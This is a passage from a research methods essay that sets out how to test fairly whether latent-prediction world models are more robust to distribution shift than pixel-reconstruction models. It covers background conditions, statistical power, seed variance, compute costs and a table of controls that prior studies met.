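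This experiment would test a simple form of reconstruction. A modern video generator differs from the pixel-only version in its diffusion loss, its architecture and its much larger training set. Comparing such a generator fairly with latent prediction would require a second experiment, in which both models train on the same broad video collection with similar networks and amounts of compute.

### Which nuisances and which shifts?

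Each version should train under three conditions. In the first, every clip has a white background. In the second, each clip has its own fixed background. In the third, the background changes at every frame. The test backgrounds should be new in all three cases.

The earlier theory and experiments suggest that latent prediction is most likely to outperform generative pretraining when the background changes, and less likely to when it is fixed. With a white background, there is no strong reason to expect either loss to do better. If latent prediction did better by the same margin in all three conditions, ignoring unpredictable detail would be a poor explanation for its advantage.

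Researchers should choose the test shifts before they see any results. They could use new colours for appearance, a different mass or friction for dynamics, and new positions of walls or objects for layout, with several strengths of each. The dynamics shift is a useful control because discarding visual detail shouldn't help much with a heavier block. If the latent model's advantage were as large there as under the appearance shift, that would suggest the model is better in general.

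A fair comparison should use the same starts, goals and recordings with and without each shift. Otherwise, baseline performance can drop even before the intended shift, as it did on Push-T when Maes and colleagues replaced expert recordings with ones from a random policy.

### Models with equal scores before the shift

Even with all these controls, the four versions will probably have different success rates in familiar conditions. One way to deal with this is to save each model at several points during training and compare checkpoints with the same success rate in those conditions.

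Matching models on a noisy score can make one wrongly appear more robust than the other. If a weak model and a strong one both score 70% on 50 episodes, the weak model was probably lucky and the strong one unlucky. When researchers test them again under shift, the weak model's luck will disappear and it will seem to have lost more. They should therefore use one set of episodes to match the models and a new set to measure the unshifted scores.

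Effective robustness uses all the models instead of selected pairs. This design would produce dozens of models with different losses, sizes and random seeds. Checkpoints from a single training run are closely related, so researchers shouldn't treat them as independent models when calculating uncertainty.

Researchers should then repeat the whole experiment with several network sizes, latent dimensions and amounts of data. A result that held only for the smallest latent state would still be informative, since that pattern follows from the argument about limited capacity.

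### How many episodes and training runs?

If a model succeeds in half of n episodes, the 95% interval for its success rate is about

±1.96 √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With 50 episodes, that is ±14 points. A measured rate of 50% is therefore compatible with true rates from about 36% to 64%.

To detect a difference d between two success rates with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

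n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / d²

episodes when both rates are near 50%. For a difference of 5 points, d is 0.05 and n is about 1,570. With only 50 episodes per model, the difference would have to be about 28 points.

A claim about robustness usually needs even more data because it compares two drops in performance. Each drop is the difference between two uncertain rates, which doubles the variance. To detect a 5-point difference between the drops, researchers would need to run each model for about 3,140 episodes with the shift and another 3,140 without it.

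Testing both models on the same starts and goals can reduce the number of episodes needed. That number then depends on how often exactly one of the two models succeeds. If that happens in 20% of episodes, about 630 shared episodes are enough to detect a 5-percentage-point difference in success rates.

But testing on more episodes doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Terver and colleagues trained their final models with three random seeds and tested each on 96 episodes for most tasks. On the simulated reaching task, their new model's final success rate had a standard deviation of 9.4 points between seeds. Testing on only 96 episodes would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points, and subtracting the variances leaves roughly 8 points from differences in training. On Push-T, the standard deviation was only 4.0 points, which episode noise could fully explain. Three seeds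 are too few to estimate either standard deviation precisely.

If the true standard deviation between seeds were 4 points, detecting a 5-point difference would take at least 10 training runs per model, even with unlimited test episodes. With a standard deviation of 8 points, it would take about 40 runs. Testing a single trained model over thousands of episodes can show that this particular model is better, but not that its loss generally produces better models.

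The choice of which epochs to evaluate can also change which model scores higher. On the task of reaching past a wall, the new model beat DINO-WM by 41.6% to 35.1% when Terver and colleagues averaged the last ten epochs, but DINO-WM led by 31.9% to 29.2% at the final epoch alone. Researchers should decide in advance which epochs to use.

A more feasible goal is to detect a 10-point difference between two drops in performance. Eight seeds per version, with 200 episodes in each test condition, would be enough if the drop varies by about 4 points between seeds. Four losses, three training conditions and eight seeds make 96 training runs. Testing each run without a shift and under three kinds of shift would take 76,800 episodes.

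The researchers should also choose one main comparison in advance. Testing latent-only against pixel-only models in three training conditions, under three shifts and at three network sizes gives 27 comparisons. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be 75%.

### What can researchers run now?

Most of the software for a small version already exists. *stable-worldmodel*, a platform from Maes and colleagues, lets researchers set or randomise a scene's appearance and, in some environments, its physics, for both training data and tests. These settings stay constant within an episode, so they can provide the white and fixed backgrounds directly. For changing backgrounds, the platform can add moving patches or replace a chosen colour with a video.

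Tests can draw each start and goal from the same recorded trajectory, which ensures the goal is reachable under the recorded actions. This makes a failure easier to attribute to the model or planner. If researchers change the dynamics or layout, they have to check again that the goal is reachable.

A fair comparison mainly needs a matched generative baseline. The platform includes LeWorldModel, PLDM, DINO-WM, TD-MPC2 and several model-free methods, but no world model trained to reconstruct pixels. Adding a decoder and a pixel loss to LeWorldModel would be the smallest useful change. The existing planners work with any model that assigns a cost to a proposed action sequence, so the new baseline could use the same search as the latent models.

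Testing would take fairly little compute. Maes and colleagues report that each planning experiment takes a few minutes on a single graphics processor. If 50 episodes take four minutes, 76,800 would take about 100 processor-hours. Training could take much more. From the times that Terver and colleagues report, 96 runs of their basic model would take roughly 6,400 processor-hours on PointMaze and over 120,000 on Push-T. A small encoder and predictor trained together can need far fewer steps on simple tasks, so the experiment should start with that setup.

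Terver and colleagues have also released their code and data, and their ablations show which settings researchers most need to hold constant. But they usually changed one setting at a time. All their world models also used latent losses, so the best settings for a pixel model could be different.

### Which controls have existing studies met?

The table covers the main comparisons and robustness tests in vision, control and text. A dash means the question doesn't apply. Only two of the experiments changed the loss alone, and neither tested new conditions.

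| Experiment | Latent against pixel or token loss? | Same data, including pretraining? | Only the loss differs? | New conditions at test? | Comparable score without the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobal and colleagues, moving dots | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Van Assel and colleagues, damaged photographs | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Garrido and colleagues, impossible events | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
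| Su and colleagues, children's videos | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yeom and colleagues, corrupted frames | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cui and colleagues, moving point | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| DINO-WM, new layouts and shapes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| DINO-WM, added pixel loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| V-JEPA Policy, different encoders | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| VL-JEPA, latent or token targets | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
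| Maes and colleagues, changed scenes | No | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Toso and colleagues, new backgrounds | No | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Terver and colleagues, design choices | No | No | – | Yes | No |
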